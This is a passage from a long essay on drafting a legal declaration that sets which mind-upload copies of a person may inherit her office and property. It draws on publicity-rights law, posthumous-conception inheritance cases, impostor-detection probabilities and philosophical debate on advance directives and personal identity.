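Permission to imitate someone is also different from permission to act for them. If Ada licenses a replica to read her memoirs aloud, that doesn't authorise it to sell the film rights, and a producer who accepts its signature can't assume that she has agreed. California won't enforce a clause that lets a replica do work a performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Ada's declaration should be at least that specific, and it should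 state separately whether a copy may imitate her voice and whether it may spend her money.

These laws concern how a replica looks and sounds. A model trained on Ada's letters that writes to her AI in plain text doesn't reproduce her face or voice, so the laws may not cover it, however convincing it is. She would have to rely on other rights, such as the copyright in her letters. Tennessee's ELVIS Act may not cover a private telephone call to her bank either, because nobody has made anything available to the public, and the bank's security department will be more use to her in that case.

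In Tennessee and California the right survives death and its owner can transfer it, so Ada could transfer hers to the trustee, with instructions to license only the holder of her office. If a hosting company then put an unlicensed fork on television as Ada, the trustee could sue the company without proving which version was the real one. The trustee would also have some power over the office holder, because an upload would need a licence to lecture publicly in Ada's voice, and the trustee could refuse to renew it.

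## Defining which copies qualify

Someone will eventually have to decide whether a piece of software qualifies under Ada's declaration. She could specify where the copy must have come from, set a test it must pass, name someone to decide, or admit any copy that accepts her terms.

### Four ways to write the definition

A definition by origin admits a copy only if it came from a scan that Ada authorised. The proof is a *chain of custody*, a record of who held the scan and when. The laboratory would compute a *cryptographic hash* of the scan, a short string of characters that changes if any bit of the file changes, and lodge the hash with her solicitor. Every company that later received the file would sign for it and recompute the hash. Whoever started an upload would log the time and the file used.

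An upload can have perfect records and still be useless because the scanner missed something. Identical files also have identical hashes, so a stolen duplicate will pass unless the log lists every authorised start. A running upload stops matching its file almost at once. From then on the records depend on the host, and whoever controls the machine can falsify them. The most likely failure is that records are lost. Over eighty years a law firm may close or a server room may flood, leaving a genuine upload unable to prove where it came from.

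Under a definition by test, a copy qualifies by how it behaves now, whatever its history. Rothblatt's year of observation is one such test. The examiners might question the copy about Ada's past, compare its values with hers, and see whether people who knew her recognise it. Memory questions are less reliable than they seem, because a model trained on her letters can draw on everything she wrote in them. She could choose a question whose answer she had never written down, but she would have to leave the answer sealed with someone so that the examiners could check the reply. She could safely use that question only once.

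Values change, so the examiners would need to know whether to compare the copy with Ada at 58 or at 80. A recognition test relies on the judgment of people who may badly want her back. Even experts had trouble telling DigiDan's answers from Dennett's, and a grieving sister would be easier to convince. A perfect test would still pass both the upload and its fork, and it might fail a genuine upload with a damaged memory.

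Ada could instead write only "whichever copy my certifier approves", much as revival trusts leave the decision to a protector. This wording works best for things she can't foresee, such as a scanning method not yet invented. But if she gives no standard, a court can check little beyond whether the certifier acted honestly, and a rejected fork will never learn why it was rejected. The solicitor she picks as certifier at 58 will probably be dead by the time anyone applies, so a stranger will decide, quite possibly under pressure from the claimants.

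The last method admits any copy that accepts the duties of the office, such as paying Ada's debts first, keeping accounts and supporting her sister. Acceptance is worth requiring, because a copy that refuses to pay the mortgage shouldn't control the shares. But it doesn't work as a definition, because a dishonest copy will accept immediately, while a careful one may want a week to consider whether it can keep the promise. Where software can't make contracts, the trustee also couldn't sue a copy for breaking its promise. Ada should therefore make the duties conditions of the office, so that a copy loses the office if it neglects them.

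Ada needs both a record of origin and a test. Of the four criteria, only the record can separate her upload from a good imitation, and only the test can show whether the upload still works. She also needs a certifier for cases where the two conflict, and acceptance can come last.

### How lawyers describe people who don't exist yet

Like Ada, people already leave property to beneficiaries they can't name. A grandmother who leaves money "to my grandchildren" makes a *class gift*, which goes to whoever fits the description, including grandchildren born after she signed her will. The class has to close at some point so that her executor can work out the shares. It usually closes when a member first becomes entitled to the money.

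Section 2-705 of the Uniform Probate Code, *Class Gifts Construed to Accord With Intestate Succession*, covers children who arrive around the closing day. The Code is a model statute on inheritance from the same body that drafted the power of attorney Act. In the version current in 2015, a child in the womb on the closing day counts as living if it survives for 120 hours after birth. A child who is being adopted then counts if the adoption later goes through. If the money is due at a parent's death, a child conceived after that death counts if it survives for 120 hours and was either in the womb within 36 months of the death or born within 45 months.

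These rules adapt well to copies. The closing date would stop a hosting company from claiming more shares by starting another 58 copies. A copy that the certifier is still examining on the closing date could count if it later passes, like the child awaiting adoption. A minimum running time would serve the same purpose as the 120 hours, preventing an upload that crashes within hours from taking the office and forcing a second succession.

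According to *Reimagining Postmortem Conception*, a 1988 model act barred children conceived after a parent's death from inheriting from that parent, to avoid trouble in dividing estates. Only North Dakota and Virginia adopted the provision at first, and both have since replaced it. In 2008 the Uniform Probate Code instead let these children inherit, and share in class gifts, if the dead parent had intended to be treated as their parent.

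The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Lauren Woodward vs. Commissioner of Social Security* (2002) best explains why intention matters. Warren Woodward learned in January 1993 that he had leukaemia. Because the treatment might leave him sterile, he and his wife stored some of his sperm. He died that October. His wife used the sperm to conceive about sixteen months later, gave birth to twin girls in October 1995, and applied for US Social Security survivor benefits for them. Officials refused, and the dispute depended on whether the girls could inherit from him under Massachusetts law.

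In Mrs Woodward's case, the court held that a child conceived after a parent's death can inherit if somebody proves the genetic link and also proves that the parent clearly agreed both to conception after death and to support the resulting child. It rejected Mrs Woodward's argument that the genetic link was always enough, and the government's argument that a child who did not exist at the death could never inherit. Silence does not count as consent, and neither does storing sperm, since a man may do that simply because he hopes to have children after he recovers. Stored sperm can also last ten years, during which he may divorce and start another family.

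Ada might store a scan so that doctors could repair her memory after a stroke, or because a memorial company offered a discount. Neither reason shows that she wanted a copy to exist after her death, let alone to run her affairs. She should therefore sign two separate consents, one to making a copy and one to giving it her authority.

The Woodward judges also criticised how a lower court had declared Warren the father. Mrs Woodward had signed the acknowledgement of parentage twice, once as the mother and once on behalf of her husband's estate, and nobody had notified the relatives who stood to lose. An upload might well similarly sign its own certificate as Ada. Her declaration should forbid this and require the certifier to notify every rival copy, the trustee and her sister before deciding.

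Ten years later, another family faced the consequences of leaving such things unwritten. Robert Capato stored sperm before chemotherapy, had a naturally conceived son, and died in Florida. Quimbee's *Astrue v. Capato* recounts that he and his wife had told their lawyer they wanted any future children treated fairly alongside the son, but his will made no provision for children conceived after his death. His wife gave birth to twins eighteen months after he died. The US Supreme Court unanimously accepted the government's view, which SCOTUSblog's *Astrue v. Capato* summarises as allowing Social Security benefits only to children who could inherit from the father under state law if there were no will. *Social Security Benefits for Posthumous Children* explains that Florida requires such an heir to have been conceived before the father's death.

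What Robert told his lawyer gave the twins nothing, but a sentence in his will could have given them a share of his property, because Florida allows a will to provide for children conceived later. That sentence might still not have won them benefits, since those depended on the state's default rules.

States differ on what can replace a signature. Section 722.1804 of the Michigan Compiled Laws, in force since April 2025, accepts either consent in a record or "clear and convincing evidence" of intent. Rhode Island's *Parental status of a deceased individual* requires only a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning intent is more likely than not. If Ada doesn't state her own standard of proof, the same upload could qualify in one state and fail in the other.

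California's rule is the closest model for her clause. Under section 249.5 of the California Probate Code, the dead person must have named somebody to control the genetic material, and could change the instructions only in a signed and dated writing. The named person has four months from the death certificate to notify whoever controls the property that the material is available. A child conceived from the material must be in the womb within two years. The executor therefore learns early that someone else may have a claim, and can stop waiting if the two-year deadline passes without a pregnancy.

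The deadline should run from the date a copy applies for the office, because a decision becomes urgent only then. A deadline counted from death suits sperm, which a clinic can use straight away, but not a brain that may spend sixty years in storage. Ada's trustee never hands over the capital, so the trust can wait as long as the law allows.

Proving whose copy an upload is would be much harder than proving whose child someone is. The Massachusetts judges could treat the genetic link as the easy part because DNA tests are accurate and anyone can repeat them, but no laboratory can establish whose brain a running upload came from.

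### Which edits should disqualify a copy

Ada's authority-based instruction to her AI passes the office to an "unedited" upload. A strict reading of that word would exclude an upload whose host has fixed a single bug in its memory, while a loose reading would include the copy from the clinic. She needs to specify which changes disqualify an upload, and research on dementia offers some evidence of which changes other people think matter.

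The psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), as the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* reports. ALS mainly takes away movement, Alzheimer's usually begins with memory, and frontotemporal dementia often changes how people treat others. Comparing the three let the researchers test which symptoms went with the feeling that a relative was no longer the same person, apart from the general effect of a serious illness.

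*Your Brain, Your Disease, Your Self* reports that damage to the patient's moral faculty was the strongest predictor of change in perceived identity. Memory loss had no measurable effect. According to *Who Are You?*, another article from the same association, the moral effect appeared even when moral decline wasn't the disease's main feature. The study's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Moral Traits, Not Memory, Considered Core Component of Our Identity*, adds that frontotemporal dementia affected perceived identity more than either of the other two diseases did.

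This is good evidence about what families notice, but it has limits. The survey relied on relatives' impressions, and the diseases had changed the patients for the worse, so the results may not apply to a clinic that makes Ada kinder. People may also say that someone "isn't the same person" when they only mean that he has changed a great deal. *The moral self and moral duties*, which used imagined brain transplants, acknowledges that its design couldn't fully separate the two meanings. It is also not always clear which traits count as moral. *Putting your money where your self is* notes that one earlier study classed conscientiousness as a moral trait, although psychologists usually treat it as part of personality.

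More importantly, Ada isn't choosing somebody for her sister to recognise. She is choosing somebody to manage money, and for that purpose the ranking partly changes. A copy that has forgotten the mortgage may seem entirely like Ada at dinner and still be unfit for the office. The dread of poverty isn't obviously a moral trait, but removing it put her savings at the mercy of a single start-up. Moral changes still matter, because the holder has to be honest with the trustee and decent to her sister. Her clause might read:

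> A copy does not qualify if anyone has deliberately made a material change to it since the scan. A change is material if it would probably affect how the copy uses the powers of my office, how honest it is, or how it treats the people I have provided for. The certifier must consider all changes since the scan together. Scanning me, moving a copy to another machine, and letting it learn from experience are not changes for this purpose. A repair is not material if the certifier approved it beforehand and afterwards found that it did only what it was meant to do.

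Under this clause, the copy from the clinic doesn't qualify. A copy with Portuguese installed probably does, but one that no longer remembers borrowing £5,000 from her sister does not, even though the deletion removed only one afternoon. A host that makes its uploads slightly more grateful to it has made a material change, because gratitude will affect which company the holder pays.

The requirement to consider changes together stops a company from turning Ada into somebody else through a hundred updates that are each harmless. Running a copy faster is harder to classify. It doesn't alter the copy's values directly, but a copy that experiences a year between two of the trustee's letters may become impatient with trustees. Ada might also want to allow an edit that makes a copy more honest. The clause as drafted forbids this, which is probably wise, because the company selling the edit would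 decide what counts as honesty.

The certifier still has to detect changes that the host hasn't admitted. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, describes tests that might help, including moral dilemmas and stories in which someone causes harm by accident or tries to cause harm and fails. Patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often treat accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible. Ada could take such tests when she signs, and the certifier could give them to each candidate. A large shift in the answers would justify searching the host's logs, but it wouldn't prove an edit, because Ada's own answers might also shift over twenty years. A host that obtained the questions could coach its uploads to hide an edit.

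### How many impostors get through

Suppose the certifier has an excellent test of likeness that wrongly passes only 2% of impostors. That would be reassuring if one impostor applied. But software is cheap to vary. A fraudster with Ada's letters could train 200 slightly different models and submit them all. Each has a 98% chance of failing, so if the results are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The chance that at least one passes is

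1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

On average, four will pass. If the genuine upload also applies and passes, the certifier has about five successful candidates and cannot tell them apart. Each has roughly a one in five chance of being genuine, so none meets even Rhode Island's standard of more likely than not.

Now add a custody check that wrongly passes 1% of impostors. If the two checks are independent, an impostor gets through both with probability 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the chance that at least one of the 200 succeeds falls to

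1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

The second check helps so much because it relies on different evidence. A model can learn to imitate Ada's phrasing from her letters, but that doesn't enable it to add a false entry to a solicitor's log.

The checks may not stay independent, though. The employee best placed to forge a custody record works for the company that holds the scan, and can use the scan to build a very convincing impostor. Suppose an impostor that passes the likeness test has a 20% chance of also passing the custody check, instead of 1%. The probability of passing both is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the chance that at least one of 200 impostors passes both is about 55%. In the worst case, every impostor that passes the custody check also passes the likeness test, and that chance rises to about 87%. Ada should therefore have the custody records kept by someone with no access to the scan, and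 the likeness test run by someone with no connection to the host.

The 200 candidates may not be independent either. If they are exact duplicates of one model, they will tend to pass or fail together. The chance that any of them passes the first test then drops to about 2%, but when that happens, all 200 impostors will pass.

Extra checks also exclude more genuine copies. If the test wrongly rejects 10% of them and lost paperwork independently excludes another 5%, Ada's real upload has a 14.5% chance of failing at least one check. She may accept that risk because an impostor in the office could do her trust great harm, compared with the little harm done by leaving it empty.

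### A cryonicist's draft

Few people have tried to write such instructions. One cryonicist posted successive drafts online for criticism and found it odd that writing them wasn't standard practice. The drafts included reasons for each request, so that a reviver in an unforeseen situation could work out what the writer would have wanted. Ada's declaration would benefit from similar explanations, particularly for the clause on edits.

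The strongest parts of the drafts concern danger. The writer would allow their brain to be used for experimental uploading only under certain conditions. One was that someone other than the software's owner could inspect the code, because an unnoticed flaw might let an outsider take over the mind running on it. A reader objected that control of the machine matters more than access to the code, and that a trained neural network can be fully open to inspection and still be impossible to understand. Both objections apply to Ada's custody records, which can show which file the host started without showing what the host did next.

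The writer consented in advance to the smallest alterations needed to keep the mind in existence or to carry out an experimental upload, but planned to work against anyone who otherwise altered their mind without permission, even if the altered version approved of the result. This plan is weak because the altered version would have to carry it out, and a competent editor would remove that intention first. In the discussion, the writer suggested a better remedy, in which an outside advocate would use part of the edited version's income to preserve the original scan until somebody could make an unedited copy. The writer also noted that scanning a brain could itself count as altering it. Ada's clause therefore doesn't treat scanning as an alteration, because doing so would disqualify every upload.

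The draft's definition of a qualifying copy was weaker. One reader complained that it didn't explain what would count as a revived copy, or how much of the writer's personality had to survive. Another proposed a secret question. The writer considered adding an MD5 hash of a key phrase, but MD5 is an old method, and attackers can already produce two different files with the same MD5 hash. Whatever method Ada's laboratory uses will probably fail in the same way within a few decades, so the custodians should compute new hashes with a current method about every ten years.

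The writer also relied on a "neutral third party" without deciding who that would be. Another cryonicist's document, by then twenty years old, had instead named specific people who were comfortable with uploading. Names are clearer than a description, but they stop being useful once the people named have died. Ada can therefore name the first certifier and specify how each certifier chooses the next.

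### Ada's clause

Ada's definition could put these pieces together as follows:

> 1. I name a custodian to control my preserved brain and any scans of it. Within four months of my death, the custodian must tell the trustee what exists.
> 2. I consent to copies being made from any scan that I or the custodian authorised in writing for that purpose. Separately, I consent to one such copy holding my office when I have died or can no longer decide. Storing a scan for any other purpose is not consent to either.
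> 3. A copy qualifies if records kept by someone other than its host trace it to such a scan and to an authorised start; it has run for 30 days without serious failure; the certifier finds no material change and no damage that makes it unfit for the office; and it accepts the duties of the office in writing. No copy may certify itself.
> 4. A model built from my letters, recordings or other data does not qualify, however closely it resembles me.
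> 5. When the first copy applies, the certifier must notify the trustee, my sister and every other copy it can find. They have 90 days to apply or object. A copy under examination on the last day may complete the process.
> 6. If several copies qualify, the office goes to the one with the earliest authorised start. A restart from a backup keeps the original date. If two started at the same moment, the certifier draws lots.
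> 7. If none qualifies, nobody holds the office. The AI pays the bills and sells nothing, and the trustee manages the investments without instructions from any copy.

Ada's earlier instruction gave the office to the first upload that the certifier approved, so anyone who could delay a file could choose which copy got it. The new priority rule depends on a date that the certifier doesn't control. It favours the upload over the second instance only because the company started the upload sooner. A coin toss would be no fairer, and it would give the losing copy a reason to demand another toss.

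Clause 4 excludes models trained on Ada's letters from holding her authority, because they are the claimants most likely to appear first. She could still separately authorize such a model to answer her post. She might regret the exclusion if these models become far better than anyone now expects, but she can change it while she is alive.

The clause is hardest on a genuine upload whose custody records have burned. It can't qualify, even if everyone who knew Ada vouches for it. Her trust pays running costs only for qualifying copies, so the upload's host may switch it off before anyone finds better proof. Ada could let the trustee pay for its server for a year while the certifier searches for duplicate records. The trustee would need a limit on total spending, because 200 impostors could also claim that their records burned.

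## Whether the declaration should bind a later self: the arguments

An upload that qualifies under Ada's clause may take over her office and then object to the limits she put on it. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued over a similar conflict between what people wrote before they developed dementia and what they seem to want afterwards. Many discuss a patient called Margo.

Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember anybody's name. Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known (quoted in Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In his example,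 she now has an illness that will kill her without treatment, and her doctors must decide whether to follow the directive and let her die, even though she is content.

### Earlier wishes against present ones

Dworkin answered that they should let her die. He thought we should respect people's choices because doing so protects their capacity to shape their lives by their own sense of their character and of what matters to them. He rejected the more common reason, that each person knows best what is good for her, because it is often false, as with people who go on smoking. Margo has lost that capacity to shape her life, and she last used it when she signed the directive. Following the directive respects her *precedent autonomy*, her right to decide in advance for a time when she can no longer decide.

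His second argument concerns what is good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains his distinction between two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are in having what one cares about come about, whether or not one is there to enjoy it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo's painting serves an experiential interest. Her wish not to end her life in dementia reflected a critical interest, and Dworkin held that she still has that interest although she can no longer understand it. So a doctor who cared only about Margo's good would also follow the directive.

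The idea of critical interests is useful to Ada because she wants her sister to have an income and the bank to be repaid, and others can do both for her sake after she has died. But Dworkin gave the earlier Margo authority only because the later one can't form any view of her life as a whole. He didn't think being unable to follow a complicated medical choice was enough. Ada's upload could think about its life as well as Ada ever did. If the upload is Ada, its views replace hers, just as her views at 58 replaced those she held at 30. If it isn't Ada, the argument from critical interests also fails, because Dworkin assumed that the same individual has them throughout.

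The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed, arguing that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so whoever decides for Margo must do what is best for her as she is now. In her view, it may be sad that Margo's earlier interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can fulfil them now. The sailor's boat is a fair answer to that, since some past wishes plainly can be carried out later.

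Dresser's other objections are harder to answer. She pointed out that before the disease began, Margo didn't know what living with dementia would be like or what treatments there would be. She also doubted that people divide their lives as neatly as Dworkin supposed, because many take life a day at a time and enjoy their projects while pursuing them. The objection about ignorance is stronger in Ada's case, because Margo could have spent a week in a care home before signing, but Ada can't visit an upload. Her ignorance matters most for clauses about how a copy should live, such as how fast it may run or whether it may ever accept an edit. It matters much less for clauses about her mortgage and her sister, which she knows well.

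The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agreed with Dworkin that a patient can lose the standing to overrule her earlier self, but thought he had put the threshold in the wrong place. On her account, autonomy involves both holding values and acting on them, and Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values long before the ability to hold them. A woman who has lost her short-term memory may still believe that helping people is good, although she can't work out how to do it. Carter lists the marks by which Jaworska separated valuing something from merely wanting it: the patient thinks she is right to value it, her self-respect is tied to it, and it matters to her apart from how it feels. When a patient shows these marks, Jaworska would let her current values govern her treatment and have other people help her act on them.

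Firlik's description doesn't settle whether this argument applies to Margo. She might have valued her painting, or she might only have liked the colours. Dworkin could also reply that a diseased brain doesn't produce genuine values, any more than a hallucinogenic drug does. A healthy upload will clearly have values and act on them, so a damaged one is a better test. Suppose an upload can't keep a new memory for more than an hour but still cares about Ada's sister. It would be a poor holder of the office, but on Jaworska's view the trustee should still help it telephone her.

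*Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (Cantor, Choi and Young, 2025) describes an invented patient who is harder to dismiss than Margo because she says what she wants. Lee, a 74-year-old retired newspaper editor, signed a directive refusing all life-saving treatment if she became unable to read and understand a newspaper. She can no longer do so and no longer recognises her family, but she enjoys music and visitors. She catches pneumonia, which a painless antibiotic could cure, and says "I want to keep living". Her daughter asks the doctors to follow the directive.

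Cantor, a law professor, would withhold the antibiotic. He argues that Lee can revoke a considered choice only if she can still reflect on what makes life worth living to her. He adds that doctors wouldn't obey a patient in her condition who said she would rather die, so they shouldn't obey the opposite remark either. Choi would give her the antibiotic. He cites studies in which people often failed to understand what life with a disability is like, and others in which dementia patients rated their own lives more highly than their carers did. These studies are some evidence for Dresser's point about ignorance, but they show only that people misjudge such states in general, not that Lee did.

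Cantor's argument doesn't help Ada against her upload. He accepts that a signer who can still reflect can change her mind without any formality, and an upload can reflect. The newest defence of directives, *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026), doesn't help her either. It uses Harry Frankfurt's idea of a *second-order volition*, a wish about which of one's own desires should lead to action, such as a smoker's wish that his desire to quit will overcome his craving. The article argues that the earlier self should usually prevail, particularly once the patient can no longer form such volitions and so can't meaningfully reject the old values. But the upload can form them, and so can the copy from the clinic, which is glad that it no longer acts out of fear.

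### If the later self is someone else

Dresser also raised the more radical possibility that a different individual now lives in Margo's body. If a person consists of psychological links, as Parfit thought, severe dementia might break enough of them for this to happen. The directive would then be a stranger's instructions about that individual's life, with no more authority than Ada's instructions about her neighbour's life.

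The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock replied in 1990 by asking whether the later individual is still a person. If she is, they agreed that letting somebody else run her affairs would violate her rights. If she isn't, they thought the earlier person had "something like a property right" over the later individual, much as people have a say over their own corpses. The comparison is weak, because the later individual can still enjoy things and a corpse can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such a right to conscious beings needs further defence.

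Jeff McMahan reached a similar position without claiming that Margo has become someone else. He held that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as their psychological connections to it do. When little connects the two Margos, the earlier one's interests hardly count as the later one's. McMahan would let the earlier self's wishes prevail if the later self is no longer a person. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that this holds only when the later self has little at stake. In her view, a conscious patient's interest in staying alive should outweigh an earlier wish for a dignified life story. By the same reasoning, Ada shouldn't be able to have a badly damaged copy deleted to spare herself embarrassment.

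Buchanan's reply doesn't give Ada authority over a healthy upload either. If the upload is conscious and can reason and plan, it is a person in the moral sense, whatever Utah's legislature has decided. If it isn't conscious, Ada may be able to own it as she owns her car, and she doesn't need a special right.

Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, defends the directive even if dementia produces a different individual. He draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a violinist who can survive only by being connected to another person's body. Thomson held that the violinist's right to life doesn't entitle him to use that body, so the other person may disconnect him. Persad regards the later patient as somewhat like the violinist, because the earlier Margo lived in the same body and her rights over it outlast her. Those rights might justify withdrawing artificial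 support from the later patient, or could at least limit what the patient does with the body. He mentions people who, before dementia, had firm views about their sexual partners or about food their religion prescribed.

Thomson's violinist uses a body that somebody else still needs, but the earlier Margo no longer needs hers, so her claim to it seems less urgent. Persad thinks that people with dementia usually remain the same person, and that such a person may overrule her own directive if she still has enough capacity. He would give the earlier wishes great weight only if we assume that identity has been lost, and especially where following them doesn't damage the later individual's crucial interests.

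His argument covers only rights over one's own body, and the upload has never used Ada's. It runs on a server where she never lived and which the hosting company owns. Ada might claim a similar right over the scan of her brain, but a running upload doesn't depend on the scan as the violinist depends on his host, and deleting the file wouldn't stop it. Supplying the pattern for a person doesn't normally give control over them, or parents could direct their adult children. Buying the server would give Ada an owner's rights, but people's rights over machines are much weaker than their rights over their own bodies.

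The argument does support Ada's separate clause on medical care. If the biological Ada develops dementia after her scan, her earlier wishes about her body would carry more weight than those of the upload or the hosting company. The argument might also apply between copies. If an upload lives in a robot body for ten years before a clinic edits it, the unedited version could claim some say in what the edited one does with that body, but Ada still couldn't.

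### Parfit's Russian

The patients in these cases have all lost mental abilities. Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* is the closest to Ada's upload because the later self in it has lost none.

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she is to think that he has ceased to exist, and to see the man who asks her to revoke the document as merely his corrupted later self. She promises. In middle age he no longer holds his old ideals. He asks her to revoke the document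 and tells her he releases her from the promise.

Parfit thought the wife could reasonably refuse, even though somebody who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one, because the craving clouds his judgement. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded, so that exception doesn't apply to him. The wife also can't refuse just because the promise was meant to resist later requests. Parfit imagined a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can refuse only if the man asking her isn't, in the relevant sense, the man she promised. She may feel she owes loyalty to the young man she married, as she might to a dead friend whose children she had promised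 to help.

As the general's order illustrates, if Ada writes "ignore any later instruction from me", the words alone won't bind anyone who has inherited her right to give instructions.

The example also gets much of its appeal from the young man's generosity. Suppose he had been a miser who made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and who softened in middle age. Few people would admire her for refusing him, although his character might have changed just as much. Readers who side with the young socialist may therefore do so because they want the peasants to benefit. Ada should ask herself whether a limit based on her dread of poverty is more like the socialist's deed or the miser's.

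*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), a reply in *Analysis*, accepts Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and tries to show that it doesn't support the wife. Parfit needs the principle that only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it. According to Beck, that principle goes with another, that no self can bind a different self. If the middle-aged man is a new self, the young one signed away somebody else's inheritance. He was entitled to give away only what he himself would inherit, and if he had done that, nobody would have had a reason to ask for the document back.

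Beck also asked why only the husband should change. Some twenty years have passed, and Parfit admitted that he remembered very little of his own life from twenty years before. If the wife is also a new self, she never made the promise. If she has changed only in part, her obligation is weaker. But her husband has also kept many of his memories and traits, so he still has some right to release her. Beck thought nobody could say whether the two effects cancel out. Also, if the young man no longer exists, the woman is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. Beck concluded that nobody in Parfit's world could sincerely make a long-term promise.

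Parfit did not need to accept a conclusion that strong, since he held only that a commitment weakens as the connections do. But Beck is right that the example treats the husband's changes and the wife's very differently, and his objection about the inheritance is serious.

Ada can avoid most of Beck's objection. The Russian tried to dispose of land he didn't yet have, whereas Ada already owns her shares. If she transfers them to the trust while she is alive, she gives away her own property before any copy has acquired it. The objection still applies to any clause covering money a copy earns for itself, so she should leave such money out. She also doesn't depend on one person's promise, because a trustee's duties stay with the role even if the trustee changes character or is replaced. Her AI is more like the Russian's wife, because its developer may retrain or replace it, so the instruction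 about her office should apply to whatever system runs her affairs.

### What changes when the later self is a copy

Dementia directives take effect when their maker can no longer decide, and the best arguments for obeying them depend on that. Dworkin's, Buchanan's and Cantor's arguments could apply to the biological Ada if she had a severe stroke, or to a seriously damaged upload, but not to an upload that can reason at least as well as Ada could when she signed. The arguments against obeying a directive remain just as strong for such an upload. If a confused patient's present interests deserve respect, a lucid upload's deserve at least as much, and Ada has no good claim to decide where it lives, whom it loves or whether it continues to exist.

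The maker of the declaration may also still be alive. The biological Ada can still give her opinion, as the earlier Margo could not once Margo had dementia. When Ada and her upload disagree about her shares, her wishes are present ones too, so she doesn't need precedent autonomy to support her, and Dresser's complaint about satisfying bygone interests doesn't apply. But the upload can fairly say that Ada's wishes about her own property don't settle how it should spend its days.

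The other difference is the number of later selves. "Follow the present wishes of the patient" is a usable rule for Margo because there is one patient. Ada has three copies, and their letters conflict. Each copy's present wishes can govern its own life, but they can't all govern one portfolio. Everyone therefore needs a rule they can rely on, which is a reason to follow Ada's declaration that doesn't apply in Margo's case.

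The argument about property holds up best. A copy that rejects Ada's terms can claim that it is someone else and never agreed to them, or that it is Ada and has changed its mind. If it is someone else, Ada has no authority over its life, but its only claim to her shares comes from her declaration. Someone offered property on conditions may turn it down, but can't keep it and drop the conditions. In *As Long As I'm Me*, Toomey (2021) supports this by drawing on the law of dementia. He argues that the right to dispose of property depends on being the same person as the earlier owner. The ability to reason isn't enough, since any competent stranger has it. Toomey mostly confines the argument to property, and suspects that decisions involving the right to life may be different.

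Suppose instead that the copy is Ada. It can then change its mind only where she could have. A living woman who has given her house to her nephew can't take it back because she regrets it. A completed gift binds her later self even if she is still competent, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of successive selves. If Ada's transfer to the trust is complete in that sense, her upload can't reverse it either. And if the upload is Ada because it has her memories, its fork is Ada for the same reason, and neither can cancel on behalf of both.

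This reasoning doesn't protect Ada's instruction to the AI, because it is a standing order rather than a gift. The hard case is a single unedited upload whose original has died. If the upload really is Ada and wants to change an order that affects nobody else, these arguments give no good reason to hold it to what she thought at 58. Her sister and the bank may have relied on other parts of the declaration, and their reliance is a better reason to keep those parts in force than Ada's signature.

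### What people say about earlier wishes

Trustees, relatives and certifiers will apply the declaration, and they may not share the philosophers' instincts. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues tested this on 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Each participant imagined themselves, their best friend or a stranger called Robin later developing an illness that would be fatal without treatment. Participants chose whether they or their friend would want treatment after substantial cognitive decline, while the researchers assigned Robin's choice at random.

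Participants watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, meant to suggest the passing of years. When the story resumed, the character was in their seventies, had Alzheimer's disease and the fatal illness, and wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. To keep the story plausible, the researchers described characters who now wanted treatment as generally happy and those who refused it as generally depressed. Participants then said whether doctors should treat the character and whether the character was still their "true self" deep down.

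| Deciding for | Followed a later wish for treatment | Followed a later refusal | Saw the true self in someone who now wanted treatment | Saw the true self in someone who now refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A stranger** | 78% | 64% | 75% | 59% |
| **Their best friend** | 77% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| **Themselves** | 59% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

Most people followed the later wish in every condition, although the character had made the earlier choice with a clear mind. Overall, 72% followed a later wish for treatment and 60% followed a later refusal. Participants were noticeably more willing to follow the later wish for other people than for themselves. The researchers had expected this only when the character insisted on the later wish, but they also found it when the character was less emphatic.

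Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own true selves more directly than other people's. When they imagine themselves with dementia, they can compare that imagined self with the person they know, but they may presume that someone else's true self continues. Participants who thought the true self was still there were more likely to grant a later wish for treatment. For later refusals of treatment, this link appeared only when participants were judging strangers.

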